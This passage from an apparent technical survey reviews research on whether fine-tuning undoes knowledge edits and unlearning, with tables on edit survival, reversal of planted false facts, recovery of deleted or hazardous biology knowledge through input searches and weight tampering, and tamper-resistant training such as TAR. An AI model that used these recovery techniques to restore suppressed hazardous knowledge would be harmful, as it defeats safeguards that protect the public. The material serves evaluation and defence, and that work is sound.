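Fine-tuning can change the weights that hold an edit even when the user doesn't want to undo it and may not know it exists. For example, a hospital may fine-tune a downloaded model on its discharge letters, or a hobbyist may teach an image generator to draw her dog.

### Rewritten facts after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They made up to 10,000 factual edits to a model, fine-tuned it on questions unrelated to the edits, and checked how many edits still worked. The types of fine-tuning were LoRA, its variant DoRA, and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

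The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
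| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

On Llama 2, fine-tuning with LoRA cut the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits from 93.23% to 50.45%. Cheng and colleagues call this the largest fall they saw, but full fine-tuning cut the success rate of the same edits to 24.36%. On GPT-J, full fine-tuning left the success rate of MEMIT's edits almost unchanged (99.10% to 98.74%), while LoRA lowered it by about 15 points. A developer therefore can't predict how much an edit's success rate will fall from the type of fine-tuning alone.

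Larger batches of edits often fared worse. After fine-tuning with LoRA, GPT-J kept 88.79% success with 100 MEMIT edits but only 66.52% with 10,000. The training data may matter too. In five of six comparisons, fewer edits survived training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, than training on commonsense questions. Edits to Llama 3.1-8B, the newest model in the study, also weakened. Fine-tuning with DoRA reduced the success of 1,000 edits made with MEND, which uses a second network to calculate each edit, from 82.15% to 63.44%.

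Partial survival is also a problem for a company that wants to get rid of an edit. If someone has planted false facts in a model, ordinary fine-tuning may remove only half of them.

### Counting the edits that stop working

A success rate can hide changes in which edits work. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning and 85 work afterwards. Perhaps five stopped working, or perhaps twelve stopped and seven others started. Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio to tell these cases apart:

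edit flip ratio = (edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed after it) / (edits that worked before fine-tuning)

In the example, the ratio is 5/90, or about 6%, in the first case and 12/90, or about 13%, in the second.

Edits that fail at first sometimes start working after unrelated training. One edit was meant to change the model's answer for the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States" and gave "English" only after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another, so when fine-tuning erases one, another may begin to work.

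The highest flip ratio Cheng and colleagues highlight is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. Some of the published ratios don't fit the success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, the ratio after LoRA was 22.39%, although success fell by only 4.76 points from 99.10%. Cheng and colleagues explain such gaps by failed edits that began to work, but fewer than 1% of these edits had failed before LoRA. They may have scored success differently for the two measures. Their success rates are therefore safer evidence, though the ratio is a useful idea.

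When an edit fails after fine-tuning, the model doesn't necessarily return to its original answer. One model's answer to where the engraver Laurent Cars worked changed from Paris to Philadelphia after editing, then to London after fine-tuning. In the examples the researchers read, edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while edits to rarer words such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear.

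### Why fine-tuning overwrites edits

To look for a cause, Cheng and colleagues compared activations in the original, edited and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning shifted the activations much further than editing did, across more layers and in a largely unrelated direction. This fits the idea that an edit is a small, local change that a larger one can override.

AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning reduced AlphaEdit's success by 35.37 points and MEMIT's by 9.73. Cheng and colleagues suggest a further reason for this, which is that the little-used directions where AlphaEdit places its changes barely affect the outputs on which fine-tuning is scored, so training can write new information there without penalty. They did not test this hypothesis.

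The hypothesis leaves out part of the mechanism. In a layer that computes y = Wx, one step of ordinary training on one input changes the weights by

ΔW = −λ g xᵀ

where λ is the step size and g measures how the error depends on y. If no training input has a component in some direction, these updates leave the layer's response to that direction alone. A missing penalty therefore isn't enough to destroy an edit, because something in the training also has to change those weights.

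Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes earlier layers, so the edited layer receives a different key. In the earlier two-number example, the Space Needle's key was (1, 0). An unprotected edit added r times the row (1, 0), and a fully protected one added r times (1, −0.75). If fine-tuning shifts the key to (0.9, 0.4), the unprotected edit still delivers 0.9r, but the protected edit delivers only (0.9 − 0.3)r = 0.6r. Protection can therefore make an edit more sensitive to small shifts in the key.

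AlphaEdit's disadvantage also depends on the comparison. With 1,000 edits to GPT-J, LoRA lowered both methods' scores by 14.57 points. After LoRA, AlphaEdit's edits were at least as successful as MEMIT's on all three models in the table, because more of them had worked beforehand.

### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning can make a model forget not only edits but also things it learned in its original training, or pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edits are forgotten more easily. They edited 50 facts and tracked another 100 that the model already knew with some confidence. They removed from the fine-tuning data any texts that shared keywords with the facts, so that training would not contradict or reinforce them.

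Edited facts usually faded faster. The table shows the percentage of each kind of fact that Llama-3-8B could still give after fine-tuning on instructions and answers. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a second network to calculate the edits.

| Editing method | Edited facts | Facts from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

With MALMEN, edits were still less stable than pretraining facts during fine-tuning, although the two ended nearly tied. All the edits had worked before fine-tuning, and nearly a fifth failed during it. The pretraining facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the researchers edited the model, and fine-tuning made little further difference to them.

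A model's confidence in an edit doesn't reliably predict how long the edit will last. GPT-2 XL originally gave Microsoft a probability of 25.8% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After a ROME edit, it gave Apple 99.2%. Wen and Zhang then fine-tuned the model on unrelated web text. Apple's probability fell to 29.7% before the model had seen half of the data, and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. After two passes, its top answer was Intel, also wrong, at 24.7%, and Microsoft was not among the top three. ROME had apparently displaced the old fact quite well, since fine-tuning weakened the edit without restoring the correct answer.

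The type of fine-tuning data mattered as well. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits lasted best when the data was short factual statements like those used to make the edits, and less well when it was web text, film reviews or instructions. MALMEN's edits lasted least well after fine-tuning on the factual statements. A company that tests an edit against one kind of fine-tuning can't assume the edit will survive another.

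Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining knowledge lasts longer than edited knowledge because a model learns it from many different sentences and stores it across many layers. An edit often relies on one phrasing and changes only one or a few layers.

### Leaving the edited layers alone

If an edit is in a known layer, the user could avoid training that layer. Wen and Zhang tried this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. After editing layer 1, they fine-tuned only the layers beyond a chosen point. When that point was layer 40, edited facts survived as well as facts learned in pretraining. They also edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five layers at a time. The edits degraded most when those five layers were centred on layer 10.

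Cheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact and reported 90.55% success after fine-tuning all layers, against 60.30% after fine-tuning only the unedited ones. But the first figure conflicts with their main results, where the same combination scored between 48.60% and 56.90% after fine-tuning all layers and 90.55% is the score for GPT-2 XL. If they used the wrong model's figure in the comparison, fine-tuning only the unedited layers preserved slightly more edits, though about two-fifths still failed.

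Wen and Zhang note that freezing layers limits what the model can learn, makes training less efficient, and can't work once every layer contains edits. It also works only if the user knows which layers were edited and agrees not to train them.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

When fine-tuning degrades a rewritten fact, the model often produces a new error. Fine-tuning after unlearning can restore the knowledge that the developer wanted to suppress. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this happening after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not overlap with the target material. Knowledge that returns this way was probably still in the weights, as in Deeb and Roger's test.

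Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo an edit even when the data is unrelated to the knowledge the edit targeted. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics or news articles. Two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, lost their effect as training continued. RMU had suppressed the knowledge more thoroughly at first, but its effect faded faster.

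The training that undoes an edit can also be short. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested versions of the language model Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.3% of the test questions correctly, and the unlearned versions about 30%. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned versions for 200 steps, with eight text samples per step. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the models edited with two unlearning methods, RMU and ELM, to the original score. The researchers' own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to training on Wikipedia text, but training on harmless biology papers undid most of its effect.

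At least one method, JensUn, has done better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model unlearned with JensUn for 400 steps still answered only 3% of questions about the target facts after fine-tuning on unrelated data, and it kept its general usefulness. Unlearning for the default 200 steps was less durable. This is good evidence that unlearning can survive some unrelated training, though only for the facts and training runs tested.

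### Erased concepts after personalisation

Users of image generators often fine-tune them to draw a particular person, pet or object. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) showed that such training can revive erased concepts, sometimes in response to prompts that don't mention them. Stable Diffusion 1.4, edited to erase cars and then fine-tuned, produced a car in response to "A photo of an airplane". In another test, 20 steps of fine-tuning caused a 12% resurgence in a model edited to erase ten celebrities.

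Training on the four dog photographs, which partly brought back guns after erasure with ESD, also weakened other erasure methods. Li and colleagues personalised each edited model with DreamBooth, a common method for teaching an image generator a new subject. The table shows how often (in per cent) the erased concept appeared before and after 200 steps of this training, with ordinary prompts and with prompts found by a computer search.

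| Method | Gun, ordinary prompts | Gun, searched-for prompts | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, searched-for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 20 → 51 | 44 → 50 | 76 → 91 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 36 → 48 | 28 → 54 | 86 → 89 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 10 → 48 | 2 → 30 | 12 → 77 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 36 → 56 | 12 → 14 | 38 → 38 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 | 2 → 6 | 14 → 26 |

A test at release can be misleading. Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as text to identify the target, had some of the best results on nudity before fine-tuning, but 200 steps of training on pictures of a dog largely undid them when the model was tested with prompts found by search. The removal of Van Gogh's style was more stable. With ESD, the style appeared in 2% of pictures from ordinary prompts before personalisation and 8% afterwards. With UCE, it stayed at 2%.

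By one measure, the concept came back less often after personalisation. With ESD, a second kind of prompt search brought back guns in 47% of cases before personalisation and 24% afterwards.

### How SHACE chooses what to leave alone

Li and colleagues found that some attention heads barely change during fine-tuning. When an erased model is trained further, the outputs of these heads also stay closer to those of the original model. An edit that relies on these heads may therefore be easy to undo, so Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, keeps those heads' weights fixed during erasure and makes the edit elsewhere.

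The selection has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune the unedited model on harmless subjects, such as a cat and a backpack, using DreamBooth, LoRA and a third method called Custom Diffusion.
2. At several points in each run, they record every head's outputs and find the eight main directions in which those outputs vary.
3. They compare each head with its state before fine-tuning, measuring how far its main directions and the average size of its outputs have changed.
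4. They rank the heads by stability and freeze the 30 most stable ones.

The comparison of directions uses the formula

similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

The columns of U₀ and U are the main directions before and during fine-tuning, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 means that every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. The measure of change in size is |log(m/m₀)|, where m₀ and m are the average output sizes before and during fine-tuning, so doubling and halving count as equally large changes.

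The final score combines these measurements:

score = S_min + S_avg − S_var − (M_dev + M_var)

S_min and S_avg are the lowest and average similarity across the runs, and S_var is the largest fluctuation in similarity. M_dev is the largest change in output size, and M_var is the largest fluctuation in output size. A head scores well only if it stays stable under all three kinds of fine-tuning.

Freezing heads clearly helped. With the same erasure procedure but no freezing, the share of pictures from ordinary prompts that showed guns rose from zero to 34% after DreamBooth. With the 30 most stable heads frozen, it was 6%, but it was 4% with 30 random heads or the 30 least stable frozen. The results appear to come from about 50 prompts, so the difference between 4% and 6% may be a single picture.

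Under prompts found by search, guns appeared in 16% of cases after DreamBooth with stable heads, compared with 42% with random heads and 38% with the least stable ones. Most of that gap existed before DreamBooth, when the figures were 10%, 34% and 28%. The experiment therefore supports freezing part of the network, but gives only weak evidence that the stability of those heads makes an edit last.

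SHACE held up in several other tests. Guns appeared in 8% of pictures from ordinary prompts after 600 steps of DreamBooth, and in 4% after two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads. Users could still personalise the edited model, whose pictures of the new dog resembled the photographs about as closely as an unedited model's did. Developers have to select the heads again for each base model, and Li and colleagues do not guarantee that the edit will survive training aimed at restoring the erased concept.

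### Reapplying an edit

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can accept that training may weaken an edit and put the edit back afterwards. McKinney and colleagues tested a cheap way to do this. The company stores the difference between the unlearned model's weights and the original ones, then adds it to the fine-tuned model:

θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_base)

Suppose unlearning changed one weight from 1.0 to 0.7, and that weight is 1.2 after fine-tuning. Adding the stored change of −0.3 gives 0.9. The company does this for every weight that the edit changed, without running the unlearning procedure again.

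Reapplying an edit after later training can work only if the edit still has roughly the same effect in the new model. K-FADE, which like CrispEdit uses curvature to limit side effects, produced updates that transferred better than those from RMU and ELM. Reapplying its update lowered the models' scores on hazardous biology again, even after they had been trained on some of the material the update was meant to remove. This restored only part of the original effect, so a provider would still have to test each model, including on the task the customer wanted it to learn.

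The remedy depends on the provider making the last change to the weights. On a fine-tuning service, the provider can add the update after every job, before the customer uses the model. People who fine-tune their own copies would have to add it themselves, and the hospital and the hobbyist may not know they need to. Someone who wants the suppressed knowledge can leave the update out. McKinney and colleagues accordingly say that their method does not effectively defend models with published weights.

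## Can someone who holds the weights undo an edit on purpose?

Reversing an edit takes no skill if the unedited model is public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 was, because the holder can use that model instead. Much of the research on editing language models also starts from public models, such as GPT-J and Llama 3, so those edits can be reversed the same way.

Someone with both copies can also subtract the original weights from the edited ones to get the change, Δ, and see which matrices the editor altered. They could then try subtracting Δ from later versions of the model. McKinney and colleagues did the opposite when they added an unlearning update back after fine-tuning.

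If the holder has only the edited weights, the difficulty depends on whether the edit rewrote a fact or tried to take knowledge away.

### Finding and removing a rewritten fact

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats reversal as a defence. Someone might plant a false fact in a model and pass the model on. The recipient would want to repair it but would not know what had changed or have the original weights.

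Their method relies on the mark that an edit leaves in a matrix. Any matrix W is a sum of rank-one matrices, the same kind of object that ROME adds:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term in the sum is a component whose size is its singular value σ, and the components are ordered from largest to smallest. Suppose a matrix has components of sizes 3, 2 and 1, and an edit adds a separate component of size 10. Deleting the largest component then restores the original matrix. If the edit's size were only 2.5, it would come second, and deleting components from the largest down would remove the original component of size 3 before reaching the edit.

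ROME's edits were easier to undo in GPT-2 XL than in Llama 3. In GPT-2 XL, the similarity between ROME's update and the edited matrix's largest component averaged 0.98, where 1 means they point the same way. For GPT-J it was 0.77. In Llama 3, no single component matched the update well (the best average was 0.37), so the edit was spread over several components. Deleting one component restored the original output for 87% of edits to GPT-2 XL but only 5% of edits to Llama 3. Deleting 15 components raised these rates to 94% and 80%, respectively.

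The table shows the best results for single edits, in per cent. The third column shows how often a separate method correctly identified the new answer the edit had inserted. The last column shows how often the model's next token after reversal matched the unedited model's.

| Editing method | Model | New answer identified | Original output restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 |
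| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Llama 3-8B | 96.5 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 62.9 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 74.4 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 71.0 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 54.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3-8B | 2.8 | 64 |

Removing an edit was easier than recovering the original answer. With 15 components deleted, Llama 3 gave the planted answer in only 6% of cases, but in about one case in seven it gave neither the planted answer nor the original one. For example, one edit made GPT-2 XL place a National Highway 45 in Venezuela. The unedited model had completed the sentence with "Georgia", but the repaired model completed it with "Mexico". Some edits also survived the attempted repair. Qwen2.5, for instance, still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

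Reversing an edit seems to do little other damage, at least for ROME. On six tests of general ability, Llama 3 did about as well after the reversal as it had with the edit in place. Its predicted probabilities also moved much closer to those of the unedited model.

AlphaEdit's edits were much harder to trace. AlphaEdit places its changes in directions that the protected facts hardly use, and Youssef and colleagues suggest that this makes the edits less prominent among the large components. Reversing them meant deleting 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, which is over half of the components in each Llama 3 matrix. The tests measured general ability only after 15 components were deleted from models edited with ROME, so they don't show whether a model still works well after losing thousands.

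Youssef and colleagues identified the new answer by training other parts of the model to read it from an edited matrix, using 600 practice edits. They made these edits on the unedited model, which the person doing the repair is assumed not to have. Reversal needs no such training, but the researchers chose the best number of deletions by comparing results with the original model's outputs. This matters little for ROME, because the results barely change between about 10 and 15 deletions, though someone without the original model would have trouble knowing how many deletions to make for AlphaEdit.

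A recipient may not know that anyone has edited the model. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary passages. GPT-J averaged 2.46 continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 without, while Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. Edits leave a detectable trace, but we can't tell from these averages how often the test would wrongly flag an unedited model.

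### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest components removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried to reverse only chosen edits, again without the original model.

Each component consists of two lists of numbers, u and v. Jiang and colleagues' method keeps the components but multiplies every number in the largest ones by a learned gate between 0, which would erase the number, and 1, which would leave it unchanged. Training adjusts the gates until the model answers questions about the chosen facts as it would if those components were removed entirely. Factual edits have most of their effect at the subject's name, so training also penalises changes to how the matrix processes other words.

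In the main test, the researchers made 100 factual edits to a model and reversed 50 of them. The table shows percentage scores on reworded questions for CounterFact edits. A good method would score high in both columns.

| Edits and reversal method | Reversed facts match the original model | Other facts match the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| ROME on GPT-2 XL, whole components deleted | 95 | 21 |
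| ROME on GPT-2 XL, selective | 96 | 74 |
| ROME on Llama 3-8B, whole components deleted | 79 | 31 |
| ROME on Llama 3-8B, selective | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT on Llama 3-8B, whole components deleted | 61 | 24 |
| MEMIT on Llama 3-8B, selective | 59 | 55 |

Selective reversal undid about as many of the chosen edits and kept far more of the others. It did worse on MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. The edits were also not neatly separated inside the matrix. Without the penalty on other words, the share of other facts that still matched the edited GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23%.

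A simpler option is to edit the chosen facts back one by one. This usually preserved the other edits better than the gates did on CounterFact, but worse on ZsRE. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, for example, editing back preserved 47% of the other edits, compared with 77% for the gates.

The method requires a list of the edits to reverse, so someone has to detect them first. Jiang and colleagues did not test how detection errors would affect the result. Their claim that edits are separable also covers only models with a moderate number of edits.

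Reversibility is often an advantage for a model's owner. A company that discovers a planted falsehood can repair the model without retraining it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may leave half of such edits working. A developer can also withdraw a mistaken update and keep the rest. But these tools work equally well on a correction the developer wanted to keep, so rewriting a fact gives little protection against someone who holds the weights and prefers the old answer.

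### Traces of deleted facts

Edits that delete information raise a different problem, because the holder doesn't know the deleted information and wants to extract it from the model. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) studied this problem. Like Gandikota and colleagues six months earlier, they favoured editing the weights, because it should protect information even from people with full access to the model. But in their experiments, the editing methods of the time often failed to do so.

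A deletion counted as failed if the answer appeared in a list of 20 candidates drawn from the model. This is a sensible standard for private data, since someone looking for a password or an email address can try all 20. The main tests used ROME to make GPT-J give a meaningless reply where it had previously answered correctly. The edits worked by the usual scores, with almost no effect on unrelated facts.

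Patil and colleagues then tried to recover the deleted answers in two ways. First, they used the weights to convert the activations at each layer into word probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. A deleted answer such as "Spain" often became likely in the middle layers and unlikely again before the last. This method recovered 38% of the deleted facts. They also asked the question in automatically reworded forms, which requires only the ability to send prompts, and recovered 29%.

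Success rates varied with the editing method and the facts edited. In the worst case the researchers highlight, MEMIT edits on ZsRE, searching the middle layers recovered 89% of the answers. Some successes may have been luck, because a list of 20 plausible countries or languages will often include the right one. But even with a single guess, one of the searches succeeded 18% of the time.

Patil and colleagues could block attempts to read edited facts from a model's middle layers, but not attempts to recover them by rewording the question. When the edit scrambled the middle layers' predictions as well as the final answer, reading those layers recovered at most 2.9% of ROME-edited facts, but reworded questions still recovered 28% on CounterFact. Adding reworded questions to the edit protected only against those exact wordings, unless the edit was so strong that accuracy on neighbouring facts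 fell by 27.8 points.

These searches left the weights unchanged, so they could miss knowledge that the model retained but that no longer showed in its activations or answers. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers reading the activations of models edited with RMU found little of the unlearned knowledge, even though other researchers had extracted it with carefully written prompts. Later studies therefore also retrained the edited models. However, *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, observes that researchers still evaluate methods that change the weights as if a model's answers to test questions were sufficient evidence of the knowledge it retains.

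### Testing whether unlearned facts are still there

A model that relearns a subject after a little training may have had the knowledge all along, or the training may have taught it again. The test by Deeb and Roger, described earlier, tells these apart by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and examining it on the others. They compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

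recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts) / (original model's accuracy on the held-out facts)

If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one scores 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. With four answer choices, guessing would score about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 47/55, or about 85%, so guessing inflates the rate only slightly when recovery is high.

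The recovery of at least 88% reported earlier held for all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent that also trains on material to preserve. The researchers used plain statements to make the model unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it, so the result didn't depend on repeating the same text.

Stronger unlearning didn't prevent retraining from undoing it. In one series of experiments with RMU, the researchers increased the unlearning strength until the model lost much of its general ability and its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the unlearned facts.

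These results depend on the retraining not teaching the held-out facts. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen any of the birth years was retrained on some of them and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on some independent facts therefore teaches a model very little about the others.

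They also checked that the test could find knowledge that was definitely present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on those the model was meant to keep. After retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays, the model scored 83% on the others.

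When ordinary unlearning of the birthdays was allowed to change all the layers, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was surprisingly low, below 35%, for the other two methods. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods seem to have removed most of the information. Unlearning can apparently work on facts that a model recently learned through fine-tuning.

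This result is encouraging for a company that wants to remove recently added customer records, but it comes from only one dataset. It also suggests that tests using invented facts can make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Knowledge of a branch of biology, for example, comes from the original training, so it may be spread more widely through the weights.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone. If the model still stored each fact in a different place, retraining on some of them might not recover the others. The test also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that can be learned independently.

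### How little training it takes

Che, Casper and colleagues measured how much effort reversal takes in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, saved versions at several stages, and added one public model, for 65 models in total. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of input search and six kinds of tampering with the model's activations or weights.

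The table shows the percentage of hazardous biology questions that six of the edited models answered correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. The last column shows conversation quality, scored out of 10.

| Method | After unlearning | Best input search | Best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
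| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Most of these edits held up well against someone who could change only the input but failed against someone who could change the weights. Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking, had the best overall balance of unlearning and general ability. The best input search raised its score by 2 points, while the best weight tampering raised it by 40.

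All the fine-tuning runs used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR, which was designed to resist this kind of retraining, was the exception, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

Some of the training material was about biology, so the models may have learned a little from it. But a single training step on a few dozen texts is unlikely to teach a broad subject, and Deeb and Roger's test ruled out this explanation for the facts they used. The exact figures apply to one model with eight billion weights.

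The results also matter to developers who never release their weights. For 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input search. The same was true for 60 models when the comparison was with private input searches from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A developer can therefore use brief fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of how much knowledge a prompt might recover, though the five exceptions show that a prompt can sometimes recover more.

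### Why the knowledge returns so quickly

Suppression explains much of the speed. If the knowledge is still in the weights, training only has to undo whatever blocks it, not rebuild it. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that one block often covers many facts, because retraining on one set of events brought back the dates of others. That would be unlikely if each date had its own block.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) broke down the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activations into components. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes in the minor components were more likely to last.

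A simplified mathematical model of training gives the same pattern. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that is reversed in component k is roughly

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k measures how much activations normally vary along component k, and c is a constant. If cσ_k² is 1 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change there in three steps. A component with a tenth of the variation has a σ_k² 100 times smaller, so three steps reverse 3% of the change, and reaching 95% takes 300 steps.

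This fits the very short training runs that Che and colleagues needed. However, the derivation assumes that the model responds almost linearly to training and that the relearning data has the same dominant components as the unlearned material. The formula also predicts that minor components eventually recover. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice they don't, because the training signals along them differ between examples and largely cancel out.

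Their experiments only partly support the explanation. If dominant components were the whole problem, moving the unlearning into minor ones should make it much harder to reverse. Doing this with RMU on questions about hacking lowered accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The change helped more when combined with another technique that also avoids dominant components, lowering accuracy from 50.5% to 43.3%.

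The theory also seems to conflict with the suggestion by Cheng and colleagues that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they sit in little-used directions. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a rewritten fact is easier to disrupt than unlearning. After a rewrite, the model must keep giving one particular answer, so even random disturbance can ruin the edit. Unlearning only has to keep the old answer from coming back, and random disturbance won't usually restore it.

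Another proposed cause is that unlearning leaves a model in a sharp minimum, where the weights meet the training goal but small changes in some directions quickly make the result worse. In 2025, Fan and colleagues tried to avoid this by steering unlearning towards flatter regions, where nearby weights give similar results. Xiao and colleagues found that the resulting changes still lay mainly along dominant components, and that relearning easily reversed these changes. A flat region protects against small changes to the weights, but someone with their own copy can keep training until the weights leave that region.

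## Can a change be made harder to undo?

Nobody can stop people from retraining a model they have downloaded. A developer can only try to make retraining slower, more expensive or less effective. Some methods adjust the existing weights, while others replace them or keep the unwanted material out of them from the start.

### Training against simulated retraining

In TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the developer includes attempts to reverse the change in the model's training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They assumed an adversary with limited computing power, because someone with enough to repeat a large share of the original training could build an unrestricted model anyway.

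They started with an ordinary safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values. They then trained the model with two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop simulates an attacker by copying the current weights and fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how much the copy has recovered and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would recover less. The outer loop ran 750 times, with the objective

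minimise λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) for those weights after simulated fine-tuning. L_TR is low when the fine-tuned copy still does badly on hazardous text, and E averages L_TR over different simulated attacks. L_retain measures errors on ordinary text and how far the activations on that text have moved. λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts, and the researchers set them to 4 and 1.

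Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + δ. If lowering a weight in the fine-tuned copy would reduce L_TR, the outer loop lowers the same weight in the original.

Tamirisa and colleagues had more success when L_TR rewarded uncertainty than when it maximized the attacker's prediction error, which was the natural choice. When they maximized the error, it rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty made the copy spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, and with enough training the predictions stayed that way for all 64 steps.

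They tested the result with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some of them 5,000. For TAR and RMU, the table shows the percentage of hazardous questions that the model answered correctly before the attacks and, on average, after them. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 31.2 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
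| Chemistry | 27.5 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Hacking | 29.5 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 |

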